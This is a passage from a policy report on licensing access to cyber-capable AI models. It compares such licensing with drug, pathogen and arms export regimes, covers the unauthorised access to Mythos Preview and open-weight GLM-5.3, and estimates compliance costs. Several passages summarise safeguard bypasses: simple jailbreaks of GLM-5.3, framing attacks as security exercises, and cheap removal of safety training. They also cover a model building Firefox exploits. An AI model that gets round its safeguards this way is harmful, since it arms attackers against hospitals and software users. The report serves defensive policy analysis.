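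A rival can also use a model's answers to help train its own, a practice called distillation. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 accused foreign developers of covertly distilling American models. It described the copies as cheap products that match the originals on selected tests but not in full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the copies no longer always fall short, citing the cyber abilities of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

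If rivals train their models on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, restricting who can ask for exploits could slow the rivals as well as the attackers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, another Chinese model, lagged at writing exploits in July. A model trained on answers about ordinary programming would learn little about attacks. The evidence is thin, though, because Kimi's developer may have had less computing power or put less effort into security work.

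### Outsiders reach Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly began using the model without permission. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group had reportedly used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg broke the story about two weeks later. The members had not used Mythos for cyberattacks and said they only wanted to test it.

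Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access went any further, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no impact on its core systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the investigation's outcome, so it is not publicly known when the access ended or what the group asked the model to do.

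On this account, the outsiders could use the model but did not get a copy of its weights. Custody limited the harm, because if the contractor had held a copy, the group could have kept it for good and passed it on.

It did not prevent the access, however, and Anthropic apparently did not notice the access quickly. A log is useful only if someone reads it, as the DEA showed with its records of pill sales. The group also got in with help from someone who had lawful access, the same weakness the FBI found in the anthrax case. Anthropic's published tier rules cover customers, but this person worked for a supplier. FSAP would require a contractor's site to register and the FBI to check everyone there who could reach a select agent. A cyber licence should cover a provider's contractors in the same way.

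David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to the model. He also concluded that China must already have breached it. That was a guess, and nobody has published evidence for it.

### Nothing to revoke

Z.ai, the Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, assessed it in September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

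Once a model's weights are released, no regulator can license the people who hold copies, because nobody knows who they are. Revoking a licence would also achieve nothing, since the holder's copy would keep working.

The developer's built-in limits offer little protection once the weights are released. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. GLM-5.3's safeguards take even less effort to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But Ament and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, met no refusals from GLM-5.3 when they presented an attack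 as a security exercise.

Price would not deter attackers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, and about $85 with the older Claude models that performed similarly. The attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, but that model did not get as far.

Hosting companies are the one remaining point of control. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so many people will pay a company to run it. A law could make those companies check their customers, as Anthropic does. These checks would stop some careless or poor attackers, but a well-funded one could rent bare hardware or use a host abroad, much as methamphetamine production moved to Mexico.

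### The gap in months

Researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding the older closed model that performs about as well. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) gives the latest figure for cyber work.

| Test | Open models | Closed models at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
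| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The best of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, index of general ability | Best open models since January 2026 | Various | 4 months on average |

AISI's short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart. In one of its simulated networks, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them but only a few networks. The networks also have no defenders.

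AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so open models had been catching up on its tests. Barry used different tests, so his larger figure does not show that they have since fallen back. The gap may already have changed again. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to be released in early November, and early results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

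The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the general gap by almost half. If Barry's figure were understated by as much, open models would be about a year behind on cyber. But AISI found a gap of four to seven months using tests it built itself, so the lower figures are probably more accurate for cyber work.

Six or seven months before August is January or February, so GLM-5.3 would not yet have caught up with Mythos Preview. But Fasano and colleagues think that models of similar ability have now arrived, and one test supports them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 percent. However, Z.ai's own results put GLM-5.3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at developing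 exploits. Together, these tests put American companies' lead over open models at four to seven months, depending on the kind of work.

### How much time a licence gives defenders

Licensed defenders have the gap minus however long they wait for access:

time to find and fix flaws = gap − wait for approval

If the gap were six and a half months, or 28 weeks, and Anthropic met its targets, the six-person firm that tests hospitals would wait two weeks for Red Team Access and one more week for permission to work for clients. It would then have 25 weeks left. Each further week of review would use up nearly 4 percent of the gap. A regulator as slow as FSAP, which in 2024 was still considering applications from 2019, would not approve anyone before the 28 weeks ended.

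This calculation assumes that the firm can apply on the day the closed model appears. With Mythos it could not:

| Defender | Direct access to a Mythos model | Time before GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners, about 50 | April 7 | About 20 weeks |
| The last of about 200 partners in the programme by June | Early June | About 12 weeks |
| A firm using the Cyber Verification Program | October 6 at the earliest | None; more than five weeks too late |

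A small testing firm could thus download GLM-5.3 more than a month before it could apply to use Mythos directly. In the meantime it could use Mythos 5 indirectly, through security products that Anthropic had begun to put it in that August, but the restriction gave this firm no head start.

Licensing could keep working despite a gap of this size, because closed models keep improving. The licence requirement could shift to the newest models and be lifted from older ones. Attackers without a licence would then stay roughly half a year behind for as long as the gap lasts.

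### Patching first

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Mozilla said it had found and patched 271 flaws in Firefox with the model. Those repairs protected everyone who uses Firefox, including people and companies that Anthropic never gave access to the model. This is a good reason to give the makers of widely used software access first.

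Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, so an attacker can read a security fix and exploit the flaw before the update reaches users. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 use these fixes to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing each.

The attacks on the newest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including setting up the experiment, and a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser without success, so this was not yet a cheap attack on any browser. The results still show that Mozilla's early access had not made Firefox safe by the time an open model could attack it, and that publishing a fix can help attackers.

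Half a year may therefore be enough time to find many flaws but still leave only days to install the fixes. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship. Without such changes, a longer head start would help less than it seems.

### Defenders outside the gate

The R Street Institute argues that restricting access mainly hinders defenders. It says attackers will keep using whatever models they can get, while companies that Anthropic or OpenAI has not selected wait for better tools. It also notes that early access has favoured large, well-known firms. The October date for small firms fits this complaint.

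Its claim that open models had already matched Mythos is weaker. Mythos had found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. When a security start-up called Aisle gave eight open models the code containing it, all eight spotted the flaw. But Aisle had already picked out the code, and searching a whole operating system is much harder. Spotting a flaw also does not produce a working attack.

In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reached a conclusion similar to the institute's. It was too early then to call the debate moot. A month later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a British and American government test, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. His argument became much stronger when GLM-5.3 came out.

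Open models also help people who cannot get into the companies' programmes. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. He is probably right about hospitals, so they benefit more from a software maker fixing a flaw for them than from having access to a model.

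The delay has therefore had some value, but mostly for software makers that got early access and could repair products used by millions. A licensing scheme could help more defenders by opening its lower tiers on the day a new model appears and deciding on applications within days. The licence requirement for a given level of ability, like a usage limit, should end once people can download a model that reaches that level.

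### Gated downloads

A developer can also send the weights only to approved organisations, which then run the model on their own machines. Z.ai took a more limited step with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access in controlled environments two weeks before it published the weights for everyone. The reporters Baptista and Chen say Z.ai wanted advanced defensive tools to reach smaller security teams and open-source developers. Most companies cannot repair much in two weeks, although Firefox can issue two updates in that time.

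Z.ai reports on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected during further training of the base model it shares with GLM-5.2. A developer can thus discover late in its work that a model needs tighter control than the last one, which is a reason to test a model before deciding how to release it.

Permanently gated downloads would suit a bank or a power company that cannot send its code to an outside provider. The regulator would know who held copies and could inspect the holders, so the arrangement would resemble FSAP's more closely than a hosted model does. Toh and Jain would allow gated downloads of models below the frontier but restrict the most capable ones to hosted or similarly controlled access.

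Anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it as easily as a scientist can grow more bacteria, and the copy is easier to move. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. A licence for a gated download would therefore need strict rules on where the licensee stores the weights and who can access them, with equally strict inspections, though a single leak would still end the restriction for everyone.

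## What compliance costs and who bears it

The six-person firm that tests hospitals' cybersecurity must spend time and money before it can use a restricted model, as doctors, laboratories and arms makers do under the older licensing regimes. Licence holders pay fees, hire staff and buy equipment to meet the rules, and wait for decisions. Some give up the work instead, and this effect is the hardest to measure because nobody records the experiments that were not done.

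### Fees

A doctor pays the DEA $888 for a three-year registration, or $296 a year. A researcher pays the same annual rate, and a manufacturer pays $3,699 a year. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, these fees fund the DEA's entire programme against diversion and brought in over $1.8 billion from January 2022 to December 2024. Practitioners paid more than 94 percent of that, pharmacies paid about $62 million, and everyone else, including manufacturers and distributors, paid about $42 million. Practitioners therefore cover most of the cost of supervising companies that handle far more drugs than they do.

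The State Department raised its ITAR fees in January 2025. A new registrant, or one that received no export approvals in the previous year, now pays $3,000 a year. A company with one to five approvals pays $4,000, and each approval beyond five normally adds $1,100, so a company with 20 would pay $20,500.

Taxpayers pay for FSAP, which does not charge for registration, although the CDC did at first. The CDC's notice in the Federal Register (1997) set a three-year fee of $13,000 for a small facility, $14,000 for a medium one and $15,000 for a large one, plus $2,000 for facilities with a laboratory at the highest containment level and $1,000 for those that made more than 50 transfers a year. The CDC suspended the fees in November 1998 and arranged refunds, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998). It planned to review each year whether money from Congress could cover the cost instead.

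Anthropic and OpenAI list no application fee, but an individual needs a paid plan with either company.

### Alarms, staff and background checks

Meeting the rules usually costs far more than the fee. In *Sweeping controls on select agents*, Brickley reported that the government expected its new rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year.

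*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with scientists, safety officers, companies and public laboratories about how the select agent rules had affected them. The interviews were too few to show how common each problem was, but they help explain why costs vary so much. When the Tier 1 rules arrived in 2012, laboratories with Defense Department funding already had strong security and had little more to buy. Others needed new alarm systems, which cost about as much to maintain as to install. Veterinary diagnostic laboratories had particular trouble because their buildings are about 40 years old on average and they pay for most of the upkeep themselves.

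Background checks and suitability reviews for work with Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous group, can cost over $2,000 a person. Some universities rearranged their laboratories so that fewer people could reach these agents. Many public health and veterinary laboratories could not do this, because their staff share open rooms and use the same space to test for many diseases. They would have had to vet nearly everyone, and several gave up Tier 1 work or left the programme.

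A small security firm has the same difficulty. A bank can put ten testers in a separate workspace and vet only those ten, but in a six-person firm almost everyone probably needs access.

Who pays for security also affects how much research gets done. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had to spend research money on security upgrades. Many drug companies avoid the expense by hiring contract laboratories, which add it to their prices. The government funds most development of medicines against select agents, so it ends up paying. Unless its biodefence budget grows, more spending on security leaves less for research.

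In another survey Morse cites, however, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the FBI check the most effective part of the rules.

U.S. space companies reported spending about $49 million a year in total on export compliance between 2003 and 2006, according to *Defense Industrial Base Assessment: U.S. Space Industry* (2007), a survey by the Air force and the Commerce Department. Relative to foreign sales, the burden was heaviest for small suppliers. Even a company that exports very little needs someone who understands the U.S. arms export rules (ITAR).

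### Waiting for permission

An FBI check for select agent work takes from one to a few months for an American, and can take much longer for a foreigner, according to Berger and colleagues. Until it is complete, a new employee can enter the laboratory only with a constant escort. Meanwhile, the laboratory pays the employee's salary, often from a grant with a fixed end date. Some laboratories have stopped hiring foreigners for this reason.

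Most institutions make visiting scientists join the host's select agent programme even if their home laboratory has already cleared them, partly because the host could be liable for an accident. Several institutions have cut back or ended their visitor programmes. The Federal Select Agent Program lets a scientist use one FBI check at more than one institution, so the hosts' caution causes much of the repeated vetting. AI companies might be just as reluctant to rely on one another's identity checks unless a law settled who was liable for a mistake.

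Scientists who study Schedule I drugs have also complained about delays. Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress in 2020 that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. She did not give an average. The HALT Fentanyl Act's deadlines of 30 and 45 days should shorten some of these waits.

One marijuana trial shows how requiring several approvals can delay research. The Food and Drug Administration cleared a study of smoked marijuana for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder in 2011, but the first patient did not enrol until 2017. The DEA caused only part of the delay. The researchers also needed a Public Health Service review that applied only to marijuana, and they had to wait for suitable plants from the University of Mississippi, the only approved grower. They lost their original site when the University of Arizona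 ended the lead scientist's contract. The small trial, of about 80 veterans, found no significant advantage over a placebo. Its results were published in 2021, but patients could have had this evidence years earlier.

The shortage of growers resulted from licensing. Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to the DEA in 2001 to grow marijuana for research. The agency's administrative law judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency rejected his application in 2009. It did not register additional growers until 2021.

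A delay is hardest to justify when the restricted thing is easy to get elsewhere. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes how the select agent rules halted John Galgiani's work on valley fever at the University of Arizona. The disease was then infecting about 50,000 people a year, and Galgiani wanted to know why it had become so common in southern Arizona. The fungus that causes it lives in the soil there, so someone with some training could collect it without a laboratory's help. The government took the fungus off the select agent list in 2012.

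### Anthrax and Ebola papers per research dollar

Dias and colleagues (2010) made the best-known attempt to measure lost research. They counted American papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law and compared them with federal research funding. For a comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the select agent rules do not cover. Morse gives their figures:

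| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The last column comes from dividing the first figure by the second. *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so something other than the select agent rules was raising costs. A rough way to remove that general trend is to divide the other two increases by the one for *Klebsiella*:

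anthrax: 5.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.7

ebola: 2.3 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.5

By this calculation, which uses unrounded ratios, anthrax papers became nearly four times as expensive and Ebola papers about one and a half times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* is a doubtful comparison. Anthrax research received a great deal of new money after the 2001 letters, and much of it may have gone into developing vaccines and tests, which produces fewer papers than basic biology. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider the kind of research being done or the rising cost of animal studies in secure laboratories. He also mentions that universities were charging more of scientists' salaries to grants, although this probably affected *Klebsiella* research too.

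Morse's objections are reasonable, although he worked for the CDC, which helps run FSAP, and co-chaired the committee that drew up the framework for the first rules. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, was also cautious about it. She told The Scientist, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that the price had risen by "maybe a factor of 5" for anthrax and perhaps 2 for Ebola.

Other results from the same study suggest the field grew. Scientists published more papers each year after 2002, and more institutions took part. New researchers entered, though they left at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call the evidence that the rules hindered biodefence limited and mixed. The study is fair evidence that each paper became more expensive, but it cannot show how much of the increase the law caused.

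Morse reports that the Federal Select Agent Program had over 400 registered facilities and more than 13,000 approved people at the end of 2012. By the end of 2024 it had lost more than 40 percent of the facilities and about a third of the people. Some of this decline came from the laboratories that told Berger and colleagues they had left because of the cost, but changes in research funding probably mattered too. Some security officials may welcome the decline, because there are fewer places where an agent can escape or go missing.

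*Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) describes a less obvious cost. Restrictions discourage research that could make an agent less dangerous, such as work on a vaccine, or show that it was less dangerous than officials thought. The agent then stays on the list for lack of evidence. The government has added two agents to Tier 1 since creating it and removed none. Wells and colleagues would instead use Tier 1 status to set research priorities, with published goals that would allow the government to reconsider an agent's status.

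They explain how a restriction could outlast its purpose but do not measure how much research the restrictions prevented. A cyber licence could reduce the problem by giving independent researchers cheap, quick access to test restricted models. Without their tests, officials would depend mostly on the developer's own evidence when deciding whether to relax the rules.

### Satellites under ITAR

Congress put communications satellites under ITAR from March 1999, after inquiries into how American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches.

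American manufacturers then lost market share, though estimates differ widely. The Economist reported in 2008 that their share of the commercial satellite market had fallen from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted looser rules, put the American share of satellite exports at 73 percent in 1995 and 25 percent in 2005. The change came in 1999, so ITAR cannot explain any decline before then.

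Other causes included a collapse in demand for satellites after 2000, when many telecommunications companies failed, and stronger competition from European manufacturers. The market was also small. In a year with 20 orders for large satellites, each order accounts for five percentage points of the total.

Some customers wanted to avoid ITAR. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, and China launched several on its own rockets, which ITAR would not have allowed for an American satellite. Thales Alenia stopped offering it in 2013 after the State Department found that an American supplier had misclassified some of its parts. ITAR therefore cost American companies some sales, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from that of the market's other troubles.

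Congress let the president loosen the controls in 2013, and the next year the government moved most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's more flexible list. Satellite exports to China remained banned. The correction took 15 years, by which time foreign competitors had won many of the customers.

### What access to AI models costs

Access to cyber-capable AI is quicker and cheaper to get than access under these licensing schemes, at least for individuals. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is far shorter than the wait for an FBI check. The hardware key that OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak users typically costs a few tens of dollars. The company Persona runs OpenAI's identity check, which uses a government identity document and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys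 for trusted cyber access*.

The risk of losing access is a bigger burden than the price of the key. A user who can no longer sign in can start recovery with a saved code, but OpenAI then imposes a 48-hour wait. Someone who loses every key and code may lose the account permanently. A user who loses Daybreak approval by turning off the required security settings does not regain it by turning them back on. These rules make accounts much harder to steal, but 48 hours is a long time for someone dealing with a break-in, so a spare key is worth the extra money.

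Some people cannot get access however much they spend on compliance. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, so a qualified researcher in an excluded country cannot join as an individual. Anthropic's exclusions depend more on how a company does business. For example, under its rules on client products, a start-up could not yet get approval to sell hospitals a security assistant that hospital staff would query directly.

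OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, so anyone who built software around it has to move to another model before then. Anthropic requires a separate application for each Claude organisation, even within one company. Approved customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

The cost per tester of an upper-tier application depends heavily on the size of the applicant. If preparing one takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000, or about $670 for each tester in the six-person firm and $53 for each in a team that fills all 75 places in Red Team Access. The small firm may also need to pay for certificates. The training and examination for the OSCP, one of the certificates Anthropic accepts, cost about $1,750 in 2025, so certifying two testers would cost about $3,500.

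### Do small defenders lose most?

The R Street Institute argues that large firms can hire lawyers, lobbyists and public relations staff to stay in favour with whoever grants access, while start-ups have to pay for them with money they would otherwise spend on research and security. It also noted in June that many of the organisations OpenAI had chosen for GPT-5.5-Cyber were already in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so a few large companies could get early access to both developers' best tools while smaller competitors had access to neither.

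The companies' individual tiers and Anthropic's separate evidence list for small testing firms partly address this complaint. They help most with ordinary defence and less with the work independent testers do for clients. Anthropic's October rules also came too late for small firms that needed access in the spring and summer.

R Street argues that a bank has the advantage over an attacker with an equally good model, because the bank can scan its own private source code and the attacker usually cannot. This is a good argument for giving banks access, but it applies less to a small hospital, which mostly runs software that other companies wrote. The hospital may have nobody to run even the best model and no right to change the code. It probably gains more when the software's maker has access than when it has access itself.

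Small drug companies developing medicines against select agents usually hire a contract laboratory instead of building and registering their own. A small hospital can similarly hire a testing firm with Red Team Access, so that only the firm has to pay for checks and certificates. But if only large firms can afford to qualify, they can charge more, and the six-person firm could lose its clients to them. A licensing law should therefore keep the cost of qualifying low for small testing firms, even if most hospitals never need a licence.

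### Who would pay for a public register?

A government register of licensed users would need staff to check applications, answer appeals and update records. The DEA collects about $600 million a year from roughly 2.2 million registrants, or about $270 each. A cyber register would probably cost more per licence, since it would have fewer holders and closer supervision.

Charging every organisation the same fee would favour large ones. As an illustration, take a register that costs $20 million a year and covers 3,000 organisations in its upper tiers, with an average of 20 approved users each. A flat fee would be about $6,700 per organisation. A fee based on the number of users would be about $333 per person:

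| | Flat fee | Fee per approved user |
|---|---|---|
| Six-person firm | $6,700 | $2,000 |
| Team of 75 | $6,700 | $25,000 |

The lowest tier could then be free, which would help volunteers who maintain open-source code. Fees could also rise with the level of access, because applications for the most dangerous work take longer to review. The CDC's 1997 fees were higher both for large facilities and for those with the highest containment level. ITAR's charge for each approval beyond five is a worse model for security firms. Anthropic already requires a separate approval for each service a firm offers, and charging for each approval would discourage firms from offering new services.

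AI companies could also pay. Manufacturers of pseudoephedrine tablets fund the database that tracks their sales. A similar levy on providers of cyber-capable models would spread the cost across all their customers and be easier to collect than thousands of small fees. But the law would have to set the amount, because a company that could threaten to withhold payment would have influence over the agency that supervises it.

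Taxpayers also have a reason to contribute, because one licensed tester who finds a flaw may protect millions of people who never paid for the test. But Congress can cut an annual budget, and the 2025 government shutdown interrupted the Federal Select Agent Program's work. Fees do not guarantee enough staff either. They fully fund the DEA's registration programme, yet a hiring freeze in 2025 helped leave 19 of its 100 specialist posts empty. If a law charges security firms fees to fund a register, it should let the agency use them to hire reviewers even during a freeze, and should require it to refund part of the fee when a decision is late.
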